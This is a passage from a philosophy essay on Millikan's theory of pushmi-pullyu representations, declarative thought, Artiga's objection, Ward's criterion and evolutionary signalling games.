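On Millikan's view, a human judgement has a subject and a predicate, and the thinker can negate it. Suppose a chemist judges with a mercury thermometer that a wax melts at 60 degrees, and with an alcohol thermometer that it does not. The two judgements contradict each other, so the chemist has made a mistake. Perhaps there are two kinds of wax, or one thermometer does not measure temperature properly. The chemist can discover the mistake without having any use for the wax.

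Agreement is also informative. In Millikan's example, alcohol, mercury, gas and bimetal thermometers all show a substance melting at the same temperature, which is evidence that the investigator can recognise the substance and that the four instruments measure a single real quantity. This fits her wider view. *Unicepts* (Millikan, 2025) holds that people discover most of the kinds they recognise, rather than creating them by drawing boundaries. If a kind is really there, different ways of identifying it should tend to agree. They could also agree because they share a fault, so agreement, like success in action, is a fallible check.

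A thinker must be able to recognize when representations conflict, since many people have inconsistent beliefs without noticing. In the earlier essay, Millikan describes a thinker who concludes that a wound treated with balm yesterday will be closed today, and then sees that it is open. He learns from this only if he takes "open" and "closed" to be incompatible and goes back to correct the way he reached his conclusion. Millikan calls the incompatible states contraries. Explicit negation goes further, because thinking that the wound is not closed means thinking that some contrary of its being closed holds, without specifying which.

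This distinction leaves a gap in her argument. To catch a mistake before it causes trouble, an animal has to respond to contraries, but it may not need judgements that contain a "not". A rat might predict what it will see around the next corner, see something else, and change how it makes such predictions before the error leads to hunger or injury. Millikan could fairly reply that this works only for what the rat is about to perceive, and would never help it learn about something it can't perceive, such as Napoleon. Even so, animals may have a limited version of the check that she reserves for humans.

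Facts that people store for no particular purpose also need a common format, because nobody can tell in advance which other facts they will have to be combined with. Millikan points out that if one premise were a mental Venn diagram and the other a mental sentence, no general procedure could draw a conclusion from them. Perception doesn't need a common format, because each perceptual system can use whatever format guides action fastest. She suggests that this may be the basic difference between perception and cognition.

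### Dead facts and signing apes

Millikan puts the contrast more starkly in a blog post of 17 September 2025, *The Origin of Declarative Thought*, where she suggests that mice learn only how to do things, and never that anything is the case. Someone going downstairs does not have to judge that each step has a certain height, because the look of the steps guides her feet. A chimpanzee in the house could get a snack from the refrigerator in the same way. Millikan thinks an animal able to learn from experience might get through its whole life with only such know-how.

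Millikan proposes that at some point humans also began to investigate how the world works by itself and to collect "dead facts", which have no known practical use. She offers the saying that if you keep something in the attic for seven years, you will find a use for it. This answers a worry raised by her own theory, in which a state has a function only if states of its type have done some good. Most dead facts may never help anyone, but the habit of collecting them can have a function if some eventually do.

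Millikan's main evidence comes from the psychologist Herbert Terrace, who spent three years trying to teach sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. Terrace first announced success, but changed his mind after reviewing films of his own and other researchers' sessions. He concluded in 2019 that apes sign only to get rewards. In his view, the obstacle is chimpanzees' inability to learn the declarative function of words, rather than grammar. That function is to share information about something that interests both parties.

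Terrace attributes this to the cooperative nature of humans, who like to share what they know. Millikan suggests the deeper cause is that apes have no facts to share. She had laid the groundwork for this idea in *On Reading Signs* (Millikan, 2004), which observes that an animal may fail to learn a sign because it cannot tell the sign from others or because the decoding is too hard. A different sign system, such as gestures instead of sounds, might solve these problems, but it would not help an animal that cannot mentally represent what the sign conveys.

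Ape signing is weak evidence for this hypothesis, because an ape that knew many facts but had no wish to share them would sign in the same way. Terrace's own explanation requires only that apes lack this wish. Millikan's 2012 paper cites a similar finding by the psychologist Merlin Donald, who wrote in 1991 that apes sign only when the stimulus and the reward are present or very close. She adds that experimenters always teach animals by rewarding them. That may reflect the experimenters' choices as much as the animals' abilities, and there are exceptions, such as rats that learn the layout of a maze without any reward.

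In *Some Different Ways to Think*, Millikan replies to the rat example by allowing that an animal might remember affordances it had no use for at the time, such as water it came across when it wasn't thirsty. It would still remember the water as something to drink. However, one can redescribe almost any useful knowledge this way after the event. A better test would be whether an animal can store information about something that neither it nor its ancestors ever had a use for, and then find a use for it.

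### Springle's objections and Millikan's reply

Springle raises a related objection to dead facts. Animals explore new surroundings, as Millikan herself says, and learn about things that they may need later or may never need. This makes the contrast less sharp, although a place to hide still has a known kind of use and the date of a battle may have none. Springle also argues that human dead facts are not entirely dead, because people use them in inquiry. But this helps Millikan, because if facts serve as premises for further facts long before anyone acts on them, then a pure description has a consumer from the start.

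Springle asks more broadly what makes human language different from the signals of beavers and vervets. In "Styles of Rationality" Millikan observed that simple signals have no contraries. Springle replies that this only restates the claim about logical form, without connecting it to anything people do with language. Springle would ground the difference in shared practices in which people explain and justify what they say and hold one another to account for it. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who taught Millikan, called this the "space of reasons". Springle suggests that declarative thought may have begun in early forms of these practices, before full language existed.

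In *Reply to Alison Springle*, Millikan largely declines this suggestion. She is no longer sure of any argument that declarative thought requires language, whether beforehand or alongside it, though she thinks language helps enormously. She also says that the inferential connections among a person's unicepts do not depend on that person's language and differ between individuals.

Her 2012 paper had already given a reason for this independence. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that people can confirm that they have recognised the same thing only by agreeing with others who share their language. Millikan answered that a person can also agree with herself, for example by looking at a square object from several angles, feeling its edges and measuring its diagonals. If this is enough to test a judgement, a solitary thinker without a language could in principle test one too. Such a thinker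 would still have to represent contraries, and Millikan does not explain how it would come to do so.

### Whether practical inference is enough

Millikan argued in 1995 that an animal needs practical inference to have pure representations, but not that every animal capable of it has them. An animal that reasons about what to do but knows no facts would therefore be consistent with her argument. It would show only that practical inference is not sufficient to separate beliefs from desires.

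In 1995 Millikan asked what an animal, as the consumer of a representation, could do with a bare fact, and she answered that it had to combine the fact with a goal. Her later work on unicepts raises the question of how the producer can keep making accurate descriptions when no action tests them. Pure descriptions would then need both a use in inference and a check that does not depend on practical success. Millikan does not set out these two requirements together, but they fit well.

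Representations of goals alone may have appeared before representations of facts alone. According to the 2012 paper, the higher animals picture their goals and use know-how to move towards them, but lack theoretical knowledge. If so, an animal can use a representation of a goal by combining it with affordances. The 1995 premise that purely directive states are useless without representations of facts would then be too strong, unless "facts" includes the information an animal gets from an affordance.

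Millikan may no longer believe that animals reason. In her reply to Springle, she notes that she wrote "Styles of Rationality" twenty years earlier, before she had the notion of a unicept. She would now have to reconsider whether animals are rational in any sense, and she warns against letting the question become a dispute about words. If she decided that animals only follow affordances, practical inference and declarative thought might have arrived together in humans, and no animal would have one without the other.

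The bee is the best reason to distinguish practical inference from the separation of beliefs and desires. It can draw a practical inference from a nectar mark, but if the mark has no other use, it is still a pushmi-pullyu representation, which both describes and directs. This holds even if a pure description needs only an open range of uses, and not negation or an interest in facts with no known practical use.

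## The objection that every representation must both describe and direct

Artiga argues that on Millikan's definitions every representation both describes and directs, whatever its owner uses it for. The bee's nectar mark does both, and so would the belief that there is an umbrella in the closet and the desire to stay dry. If Artiga is right, beliefs that only describe and desires that only direct could never arise, with or without practical inference.

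### Artiga's argument

Artiga illustrates the theory with the red-backed salamander, which forages much less when the water around it smells of garter snakes. One mechanism detects the smell and produces an internal signal, and another receives the signal and reduces foraging. Foraging less helped past salamanders only when a predator was nearby. At other times, they missed food or a chance to mate. So the signal represents that a predator is near.

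Artiga generalises from cases like this. Without his technical vocabulary, the argument goes as follows:

1. Every representation stands between a producer and a consumer. The producer has the function of helping the consumer by making the representation when some condition holds. The consumer has the function of producing some effect or set of effects, and it normally succeeds because the condition holds.
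2. So for every representation there is a condition that explains the consumer's past successes, and an effect that the representation has the function of making the consumer produce.
3. A representation describes the condition that explains the consumer's success.
4. A representation directs its consumer to produce the effect that it has the function of making the consumer produce.
5. So every representation both describes and directs.

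The first three steps are Artiga's statement of Millikan's general theory, and the fourth is what Millikan has to add to get pushmi-pullyu states. Because the theory is meant to explain what representations are, much as chemistry explains what water is, the conclusion rules out even the possibility of a representation with only one of the two contents.

The argument applies only to theories in which the consumer helps fix content. Philosophers such as Karen Neander, who look only at what the producer has the function of detecting, can ignore it. They also tend to say little about pushmi-pullyu states.

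Artiga thinks this conclusion removes the main reason for believing in pushmi-pullyu representations. They seemed to explain where desires and commands come from, since simple states had both descriptive and directive content, and the two separated in more complex animals. If the two can't separate, Artiga sees no advantage in the pushmi-pullyu account over a simpler theory on which the salamander's signal only describes a predator. The simpler theory doesn't explain desires either, so neither theory is better on this point. Artiga leaves open whether philosophers should give up pushmi-pullyu states or revise the general theory.

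### Whether every desire describes

The argument is weaker for desires than for beliefs. Premise 1 requires the producer to make the representation when some condition holds. That requirement fits the salamander's signal but is odd for a directive. *Millikan’s teleosemantic machinery* explains that the producer of a descriptive representation has the function of making a sign that matches some state of affairs, so that the consumer can do its job when that state of affairs obtains. The producer of a directive representation has the function of making something that guides the consumer's action, and the consumer has the function of making the world match it. Artiga's first premise defines all representation by the descriptive case, so every representation turns out to describe.

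Artiga replies that a consumer always needs some circumstances to be right if it is to produce its effect, and that an explanation of its success will mention them. This is true, but it doesn't follow that the representation describes those circumstances. By Artiga's own first premise, the condition that the consumer needs must also be the one in which the producer makes the representation. A builder who follows a blueprint needs bricks, but the blueprint does not represent that there are bricks, because the architect did not draw it in response to any.

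Thirst is a harder case for Millikan. A shortage of water in the body both causes thirst and explains why drinking benefits the animal, just as the predator plays both roles for the salamander. Thirst therefore describes the state of the body as well as directing the animal to drink. Millikan can accept this, since she already treats the rat pup's hunger as a pushmi-pullyu state.

But she also writes that the systems that make desires have the job of producing ones that would benefit their owner if fulfilled. A critic could conclude that a desire to climb Mount Everest backwards, Millikan's example, describes the climb as good for the climber. She has a better answer here, because "the climb would be good for the climber" doesn't explain why it would be good, whereas the nearby predator explains why it was good for the salamander to stop foraging. A desire describes something only if it has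 a specific condition behind it, as thirst has a shortage of water. So pure desires are possible, though the most basic bodily urges are probably not among them.

### States tied to particular effects

For beliefs, the natural reply is to amend premise 4 so that a state directs only if it has the function of producing some particular effect. The philosopher Kim Sterelny distinguishes coupled representations, which are tightly linked to a response, from decoupled ones, which their owner can use in many different decisions. Beliefs are decoupled and do not have the function of producing any particular effect, so they only describe.

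Artiga finds this idea in both Papineau and Millikan. In *The Roots of Reason* (2003), Papineau writes that an internal state no longer devoted to specific behaviour "will cease to have any imperative content". In *Varieties of Meaning*, Millikan considers representations of properties that help an animal pick out useful objects. She says these are not pushmi-pullyu representations, because nothing settles in advance which practical purposes they will serve.

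The number of effects cannot be what matters, since the rat that presses a lever only when hungry has two responses to the light but still has a pushmi-pullyu state. So the amendment has to allow for particular sets of effects, and this gives Artiga a way to object.

Artiga imagines beavers that have no standard response to a tail slap. Some hide, some run away, some go to the burrow to protect it, some head for the splash to attack the predator, and some stop to think. In this scenario, all these responses have helped to keep the signal in use. The slap still describes danger, because none of the responses would have done any good unless a predator was around. But working this out requires knowing which responses count, since a beaver that happened to scratch itself when it heard the slap would have no bearing on what the slap means. The responses that count are the ones the slap has the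 function of producing. Even if they form a very broad set, premise 4 implies that the slap directs beavers to produce a response from that set.

This is the best part of Artiga's case because it uses Millikan's own account of descriptive content. She says that the umbrella belief is about the umbrella because its various uses all require the umbrella to be in the closet, so she cannot also say that the belief has no definite uses.

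### Guiding a user and having effects on it

Millikan replied in a comment in *Erkenntnis*, which her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists under 2023. She holds that Artiga's argument rests on misunderstandings of her position and leaves out central features of her theory that are incompatible with the conclusion.

Under Millikan's 1995 definition, a directive representation guides its user to bring about what would satisfy it. Artiga quotes this definition, but premise 4 omits satisfaction and mentions only an effect that the representation has the function of making its consumer produce. The two differ if a state can have the function of contributing to an effect that is not what would satisfy it.

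Artiga doubts that there can be such a difference. He considers the objection that a representation merely helps its consumer and does not make it do anything in particular. He replies that helping a consumer is just contributing to how it performs its functions. But a contribution need not determine what the consumer is to do, since a street map can help one person reach the station and another avoid it.

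The set of effects a belief can have is not yet a satisfaction condition. Someone with the umbrella belief might use it to fetch the umbrella, to conclude that Susan has returned it, or to move it before a forgetful guest can borrow it. If the belief directs her to do all these things, hardly any belief is ever satisfied. If any one of them is enough, the belief is satisfied even if she wants to stay dry but absent-mindedly moves the umbrella to the attic and gets soaked. The belief could instead direct her to do whichever of them serves her present purpose. That gives sensible results, but then her purpose determines what she is to bring about, and the belief only helps her do it.

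The animal with ten landmarks and four needs shows the same thing. Its record of the oak's position helps it to go north from the oak when it is thirsty and east when it is hungry. Suppose it acquires a fifth need, for nesting material, which it can find south-west of the oak. The unchanged record now helps it to go south-west, although no earlier use of the record had that effect. Every use requires the oak to be where the record puts it, so the descriptive content stays the same while the list of effects grows. If the record has the function of helping the animal to reach whatever it needs, the other nine landmark records have that function too, so it can't be what this record in particular directs the animal to do.

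Artiga also argues that without a definite set of effects, nothing would determine whether a state describes one condition or another. But a general rule can determine this as well as a list of effects can. The animal's combining mechanism lasted because it could take the record of any landmark and any need and send the animal the right way, provided the records matched the real positions. A record the animal made yesterday therefore has a definite content even if the animal has never used it, just as the chameleon's new pattern already has the function of hiding the chameleon.

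A critic might say that the oak record does direct, but only conditionally: go north if thirsty, go east if hungry. The animal with the direct design contains exactly these instructions, and the two animals might behave the same way for years. Their behavior differs only when a new need arises, because the direct design then needs a new instruction for the oak and the other design does not. Whether a state directs therefore depends partly on how it produces its effects, and not only on what those effects are.

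Guiding a user to produce something therefore differs from having effects on the user, and premise 4 is false as it stands. Millikan still needs a general account of what guiding involves.

### Ward's criterion

Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, offers an account of this kind. William Ramsey asked what a state has to do within a system to count as a representation, and warned against answers that are too generous. The immune system, for example, responds reliably to infections but doesn't represent them. Ward sees the same danger with states that produce behaviour. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, a muscle contracts. Saying that the firing tells the muscle to contract adds nothing to the causal explanation. Ward calls such a state a *trigger*.

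On Ward's view, a directive state is a representation only if it makes a specific contribution to some outcome and could do so through different behaviours. A state of the premotor cortex can bring about grasping with different fingers or from different starting positions, depending on the object. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to the shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. Saying that these states represent an outcome explains how the outcome stays the same when the movements have to change. A state that has always led to the same grasp still qualifies if it would lead to a different one after the loss of a finger.

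A contribution is specific, roughly, if small changes in the state make small changes in the outcome. States of the cerebellum keep a person balanced, and nobody can throw a ball well without balance. But these states do not represent throwing, because they also contribute to many other actions.

Ward does not apply this requirement to beliefs, but it fits them well. If the umbrella's owner comes to believe that it is in the car, she goes to the car instead of the closet, but her goal stays the same. Her goal does change if she stops wanting to keep dry. So the desire makes a specific contribution to the outcome, and the belief is more like balance. The requirement supplies much of what Millikan needs "guide" to mean.

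| State | Behaviour it leads to | Outcome it contributes to | Directive representation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor neuron firing | Fixed | Fixed | No, it is a trigger |
| Premotor state for grasping | Varies | Fixed | Yes |
| Belief about the umbrella | Varies | Varies with the owner's purpose | No |

Ward's view looks like the opposite of the coupled-state amendment, under which a state directs because it is tied to a response. Ward holds that a state tied to a single behaviour is not a directive representation. He points out that many philosophers who study signalling hold a view like the amendment, and suggests that the two views can be reconciled if a directive state is tied to an outcome rather than to a particular movement.

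Carolyn Price's earlier account, in *Functions in Mind* (2001), starts from the purposes a movement serves. A person may raise an arm to greet a friend or to keep the sun out of her eyes. The movement has no single function, so we have to mention her goal to explain why it was appropriate. The heart, by contrast, always moves the blood for the same purpose, so there is no need to say that it represents a goal.

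Ward objects that this makes representation depend on what a movement is for, regardless of what goes on inside the system. A bacterium may whip its flagellum to move towards food or away from danger, but the mechanism that drives the flagellum could be extremely simple. Price may also mean that a different inner state must prompt the movement on each occasion. That would meet the objection, but Ward sees no reason why one state's content should depend on whether other states can cause the same behaviour.

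Price and Ward both count the bee's dance as directive, but for opposite reasons. According to Price, different dances can prompt the same flying movements, which may take a bee to different places depending on the wind. For Ward, the dance is directive because a single dance gets the bee to one place by whatever flying the wind requires. They disagree about an animal that navigates back to its birthplace to mate. Price thinks it has no need to represent this goal, because its journeys always have the same function. Ward thinks it could represent the goal if a single state made it swim in water and fly in air.

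Ward does not discuss the hen's food call, but the criterion can be used to test Millikan's main example. Suppose a fence separates the chick from the hen. If the call only starts the chick walking towards the sound, so that it keeps pushing against the fence, the call is close to a trigger. It may describe food, but it doesn't direct the chick to come and eat. If the chick goes round the fence or squeezes under it, the call brings about one outcome in several ways, and so it directs. An experimenter could play recorded food calls from behind a fence, along with other sounds for comparison, since a chick might go round the fence just to be near its mother.

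A chick that finds its way round a fence raises a different problem for Millikan. She assumes that the hen's call works without practical inference, but a chick that adjusts its route might be combining a goal with a fact. It can adjust its route without practical inference only if something simpler steers it, such as a tendency to follow an obstacle until it can turn towards the sound again. This is possible, but it limits her example more than she suggests.

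It also matters how finely one counts behaviours. A chick that starts to the hen's left takes different steps from one that starts to her right. If these are different behaviours, even the simplest approach reflex meets Ward's condition. Ward acknowledges the problem, noting that a motor neuron could be said to have several ways of contracting a muscle because it releases its transmitter at several places. One possible answer is to let the purpose of the explanation decide, but this won't suit Millikan, who thinks that content does not depend on what anyone wants to explain. Ward's alternative is to count two behaviours as different only if the consumer treats them differently. That is closer to Millikan's approach, though Ward warns that it may be circular.

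Ward's criterion would defeat Artiga's argument, because a state could have the function of producing an effect and still not direct anyone to produce it. But it would probably rule out directive content in the simplest signals, such as the salamander's, which Millikan regards as the clearest cases of states that both describe and direct. She would do better to adopt the requirement of a specific contribution without that of different behaviours, since the first is enough to keep beliefs from having directive content.

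### Detaching one content from the other

Even if pure representations are possible, it is not obvious how pushmi-pullyu representations could become pure. Some philosophers have turned Millikan's contrast between pushmi-pullyu states and conjunctions into a test. If a creature can use the descriptive part of a state alone as a premise, or if it made the state by joining two that it already had, the state was a conjunction and never a pushmi-pullyu representation. A creature may still reason with a pushmi-pullyu state, as long as it uses the whole state.

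A monkey that climbs a tree whenever it hears the leopard call may also have learned that baboons leave the fig trees when a leopard is about. If it hears the call and concludes that nobody is guarding the figs, it has used the description of the leopard to draw a conclusion that has nothing to do with climbing. For this monkey, the call produces a conjunction of a description and a directive, or perhaps a pure description from which it works out that it should climb.

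If the test is right, no pushmi-pullyu state ever splits in two, because a state that can be split was never a pushmi-pullyu state. But later animals can respond to the same kind of signal in a new way. The leopard call might sound the same after a thousand generations and yet no longer be a pushmi-pullyu signal, because the descendants respond to it differently. This fits Millikan's theory, in which content depends on the consumer. It also means that an explanation of how beliefs and desires arose has to describe changes in consumers and need not show how one state could split.

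The test depends on what a creature can do, whereas a representation's function in Millikan's theory depends on what has proved useful in the past. If a single monkey makes the inference about the figs once by chance, it passes the test, but the function of leopard calls has not changed. To make the test fit her theory, she should count the ability to detach a description only where evolution or learning has kept it because it was useful.

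Philosophers who favour the test also answer Artiga more generally. They think the case for pushmi-pullyu states does not depend on any one theory of content, because we need such states to explain how creatures fit their behaviour to changing surroundings without inference. If Millikan's theory cannot accommodate such states, they count that against the theory. But they would confine the notion to primitive systems, which make up most of the living world, and they see little or no use for it in the signals of complex animals, the perception of affordances, or human thought and language. They also consider pushmi-pullyu states borderline representations at best, because these states can guide behaviour without inference.

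Confining pushmi-pullyu states to primitive systems would avoid one difficulty. Artiga points out that anyone who limits these states to "basic" representations must find an objective property that makes a state basic and explains why its content is different. Millikan makes this harder because she also counts some sophisticated representations as pushmi-pullyu, such as the sentence "No, Johnny, we don't eat peas with our fingers", which both describes what people do and directs Johnny to do the same. The property would have to distinguish this sentence from others that are just as complex.

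However, the test does not support such a narrow restriction. It distinguishes states whose descriptive and directive parts a creature can use separately from states whose parts it can't, and one creature can have both kinds. A person who can reason about almost anything still blinks without reasoning when something comes near her eye. Anna's intention to take the train also qualifies as a pushmi-pullyu state, because she uses the whole intention when she plans her evening. There may be other reasons to doubt that human thought contains many pushmi-pullyu states, but the ability to infer is not enough to exclude them.

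### What a defender of separation has to say

A defender of Millikan can reject premise 1 for directives and premise 4 for descriptions. The defender should replace premise 4 with the claim that a state directs only if it determines what its user is to bring about. The hen's call meets this condition because it leaves the chick nothing to choose, but the umbrella belief doesn't, since its owner can use it for any purpose to which the umbrella's location is relevant.

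This answer requires Millikan to give up part of what she said about perception in 1995. She argued there that when an animal perceives the layout of its surroundings, it also represents possible actions, such as passing through a gap or grasping an object. She took the representation of a possible action to be directive because it serves its function only if the animal sometimes acts on it. Artiga cites this passage as evidence that even loosely coupled states direct, and it does support him. A belief that there is an umbrella in the closet represents, in much the same sense, that its owner could fetch one. Such beliefs would also have no function if people never acted on them, directly or indirectly, so by the 1995 reasoning the umbrella belief would be directive too.

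Millikan's 2004 remark about properties suggests that she later drew the line more narrowly. The 1995 paper also contains a better reason for treating some perceptions as directive, which is that they directly control movement. When a monkey reaches for a branch, seeing a thicker branch makes it open its hand wider without working anything out. Hunger or fear may determine whether the monkey reaches at all, but its visual and motor systems already link each thickness of branch to a grip. The percept then directs in the same limited way as the conditional instructions in the direct design, whereas the belief about the umbrella is not linked to any ready-made movement.

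So a description can be pure if its user can put it to new uses without first acquiring a new response for each one. In the oak example, a mechanism that combines positions makes this possible, and by Millikan's standards that mechanism draws practical inferences. But the answer to Artiga requires only that something other than the description determines the animal's goal, not that the animal reaches the goal by inference.

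## The view that flexible use separates description from direction without inference

Some philosophers explain the separation of facts from goals by flexible use. On this view, a state might lose its tie to one action simply because its owner comes to use it for many things. The state could then be purely descriptive even if its owner does not reason.

### States that serve several purposes

Papineau proposes that a state stops directing once it is no longer devoted to specific behaviour. The frog is an example of an animal whose states are still devoted in this way. Papineau reports that frogs seem to have no general system for making decisions. One channel of sensory information guides a frog's prey-catching, another guides it round obstacles, and a third makes it jump away from looming threats. Damage to its optical system can remove one of these abilities and leave the others intact.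 Each signal guides only one kind of behaviour because the other systems have no access to it.

Papineau argues that what an animal's states describe depends partly on whether it uses one visual system for all its purposes. He discusses the kimu, an imaginary species invented by the philosopher Paul Pietroski. The kimu have one enemy, the snorf, which hunt them at dawn and are bad at climbing hills. A mutation gives some kimu a state that makes them approach red things, so they climb the hills to see the sunrise and escape the snorf, and the mutation spreads. Pietroski thinks the new state obviously represents red. Papineau replies that if the state does nothing except get the kimu uphill, it represents the absence of snorf, since approaching red things does them no other good. But if it also helped them find apples and avoid blood, redness might be the only condition that all these successes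 had in common, and the state would then represent red.

Adding uses can turn a state about one practical matter into a state about a feature of the world. The multiple-use view therefore has the advantage of explaining both where neutral descriptions come from and how states lose their directions. It still faces Artiga's reply that even a broad set of effects is a set of effects, so a kimu with three fixed responses to red may have a state with three directions.

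### Savings in storage and updating

Armin Schulz argues in *Efficient Cognition* (2018) that efficiency drives the change. In a review of the book, Drayson (2018) contrasts this with the work of Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kim Sterelny, who emphasised the complexity of the environment. Schulz explains in *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making* that making decisions with representations tends to be slower than reflex and to need more attention, but it removes redundancy. An animal that relies on reflexes often has to link many different perceptions to the same response.

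Schulz's example is an ape that has to decide whether to join a coalition. Suppose, for illustration, that other apes can make an offer in six ways and that five kinds of coalition are worth joining. An ape with only reflexes needs 30 links, one for each combination. Another ape might have six links to a state that registers an offer, five to a state that registers an attractive coalition, and one from the two states together to accepting, for a total of 12. If one kind of coalition stops being attractive, the ape with only reflexes has to change six links, while the other has to change one.

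The second ape combines two facts with each other but neither with a goal, and it accepts when both states are present. Schulz calls this cognitive representational decision making and treats the representation of goals as a further development, in which the animal computes its response instead of looking it up in a table. Animals can therefore save resources before they have any goals to reason from, which fits the view that descriptions can separate from directions without practical inference. The representation of goals fits Millikan's view better, because an animal that computes what to do from what it wants and what it perceives is making a practical inference. The combining design for the animal among ten landmarks saved resources in this way.

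Schulz expects representational decision making to be useful where the right response depends on many perceptual states, is fairly easy to compute and changes often. Millikan's and Sterelny's accounts favour similar environments, but they appeal to things that reflexive animals cannot do, whereas Schulz thinks the benefit lies in doing the same things more efficiently. The philosopher Shannon Spaulding questioned this contrast and suggested that an animal might make some decisions only because it can represent its options. Schulz conceded that some causal decisions are hard to make by reflex. For example, an animal that knows that A causes both B and C can see at once that to get B it should interfere with A rather than C. Schulz answered that a reflexive animal could imitate this if it learned quickly enough. But it would still have to learn from experience, so the two animals would differ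 on the first attempt.

Efficiency explains why a change spreads, but it does not show whether the ape's two intermediate states are pure descriptions, because all their uses may be fixed in advance. Philosophers have studied that question most precisely in simple mathematical models of signalling.

### A game whose signals are neutral

David Lewis introduced signalling games in *Convention* (1969). In one such game, a lookout on the roof of a house can see whether visitors are heading for the north gate or the south gate, and a greeter indoors has to meet them but can't see out. The lookout can ring a bell once or twice. If the greeter goes to the correct gate, both players get a payoff of 1, and otherwise both get nothing. The visitors are equally likely to head for either gate, and neither signal has a meaning at the start.

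The lookout has four possible strategies and the greeter has four. Their average payoffs are as follows:

| Lookout's strategy | Greeter: one ring, north; two, south | Greeter: one ring, south; two, north | Greeter: always north | Greeter: always south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, one ring; south, two | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| North, two rings; south, one | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always one ring | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
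| Always two rings | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two pairs of strategies earn the full payoff, and Lewis called them signalling systems. Which system the players use is arbitrary, so it is a matter of convention.

The lookout and the greeter can arrive at a signalling system without planning to. Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, describes a simple way of learning. The lookout has an urn for each state, containing a ball for each signal, and the greeter has an urn for each signal, containing a ball for each act. The lookout draws from the urn for the current state and sends the signal drawn. The greeter then draws from the urn for that signal and performs the act drawn. If the greeter reaches the right gate, both return their balls and add another of the same kind, so successful choices become more likely. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*,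 notes that evolution can have the same result. When successful strategies spread through a population, the population will almost surely reach a signalling system in this game. But it can get stuck with partial communication when one state is more common than the other, or when there are more than two states, signals and acts.

Suppose the players settle on one ring for north. The ring could mean "the visitors are at the north gate" or "go to the north gate". Nothing in the game favours either reading, because the lookout rings once in exactly one state and the greeter responds with exactly one act. Lewis called such signals neutral. Franke (2012), in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, describes the meanings that evolve in these games as apparent hybrids of assertions and directives. This description is very close to Millikan's account of the hen's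 food call, and the philosopher William Harms has used these models to develop her theory. The question is what to add to the game to get a signal that is only a report or only a command.

### Who has to deliberate

Lewis classified signals by who has to deliberate about what to do. A signal is indicative (descriptive, in Millikan's terms) if only the receiver has to deliberate, and imperative (directive) if only the sender does. Huttegger gives the example of a doctor, who usually tells patients what to do because they could not work it out from the diagnosis. By contrast, someone who has to make her own decision wants information from other people rather than orders.

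Huttegger applies the idea to animals. California ground squirrels usually give one alarm call for predators in the air and another for predators on the ground, but they sometimes give the "air" call for a ground predator that is close and the "ground" call for a hawk that is far away. Huttegger suggests that the call for a close predator is a command to hide, while the call for a distant one is a report that leaves the other squirrels to decide what to do. The observations also fit a reading on which both calls are descriptions, one meaning that danger is near and the other that it is far away.

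Brutus, a chimpanzee in the Taï forest, is a more persuasive case. When he drummed on one tree and then another, his group changed direction and followed the line between the trees. When he drummed twice on the same tree, the group rested for about an hour. He could combine the two signals to call for a rest and then a change of direction. Huttegger thinks one could describe these signals as reports, but only in a complicated way.

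Huttegger then adds deliberation to the game. Each player chooses whether to deliberate as well as which signal to send or which act to perform, so each now has 16 strategies. In one state, such as a nearby predator, the players succeed only if the sender deliberates and the receiver acts at once. In the other, such as a distant predator, the sender has to signal without deliberating and the receiver has to deliberate.

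A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing strategy alone, and it is strict if either player would do worse by doing so. This game has 54 equilibria in which the players do not randomise, but only two are strict. In both, the players use a signalling system and the appropriate player deliberates in each state. Every simulated population reached one of these two equilibria, with about half reaching each, and Huttegger proved that almost every starting mixture of strategies leads to one of them. Signals that qualify as commands under Lewis's test can therefore evolve together with signals that qualify as reports.

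This result depends on a rule that gives no payoff when the wrong player deliberates. Huttegger relaxed the rule by giving half the payoff when the players swap roles, which produced four more strict equilibria with an average payoff of three quarters. In these, one player always deliberates, so the signals are either all reports or all commands. Simulated populations reached each of the two best equilibria about 40 per cent of the time and each of the other four about 5 per cent. As the penalty for swapping roles shrinks, the distinction between reports and commands matters less, and if deliberating makes no difference to anyone's payoff, the signals are neutral again.

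The model is good evidence that evolution can divide the work of deciding between sender and receiver when the division is advantageous, but it is weaker evidence about content. At either of the two best equilibria, a receiver who deliberates about a given signal always performs the same act. The model gives deliberation a penalty and a benefit, but no further information that could change the act. By Papineau's standard, the signal is still devoted to one routine. Kevin Zollman raised a related objection in *Separating Directives and Assertions Using Simple Signaling Games* (2011), which is that each of Huttegger's signals goes with exactly one state and one act, whereas a report should leave the act open and a command should leave the state open.

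### One sender and two receivers

Zollman's own game, which Chen describes, has a second receiver and no deliberation. Suppose the house also has a patroller, who must cover the gate the visitors are not using. If they come to the north gate, the greeter should go north and the patroller south, and if they come to the south gate, the two guards should swap. The lookout may send the guards the same signal or different ones, and all three receive a payoff only if both guards go to the right gate.

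One solution is a bell that both guards hear. One ring means the visitors are at the north gate, and when they hear it, the greeter goes north and the patroller goes south. The ring matches where the visitors are perfectly, but someone who knew only that a guard had heard one ring could not tell which way that guard would go. Zollman counts such signals as assertions.

The lookout could instead send each guard a coloured card. A guard who gets a red card goes north, and a guard who gets a blue one goes south. When visitors come to the north gate, the lookout sends red to the greeter and blue to the patroller. The colour always matches where the guard goes, but someone who saw the card could not tell where the visitors were without knowing which guard received it. Zollman counts these signals as directives.

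This is a much better model of the multiple-use view than Huttegger's. The guards can be parts of one animal, such as a feeding system and an escape system that both use what the animal sees. Each responds in a fixed way, and neither makes an inference. The signal they share has no single act attached to it overall, but it does have one for each guard. For the greeter, one ring still goes with both visitors at the north gate and going north, as it did before the patroller arrived. The signal becomes a pure assertion only if we average over the two guards.

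Millikan would look at each consumer separately. For her, one ring describes the same thing to both guards but directs them differently, so the game separates the description from any one direction. This falls short of a description without direction, but it still matters. Suppose the house hires a third guard to carry luggage. With the bell, the lookout carries on as before and the new guard learns what to do at each signal. With the cards, the lookout has to learn which card to send the new guard. A sender that only describes does not need to know its receivers' jobs, and this could favour descriptions well before any receiver can reason.

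### Measuring what a signal carries

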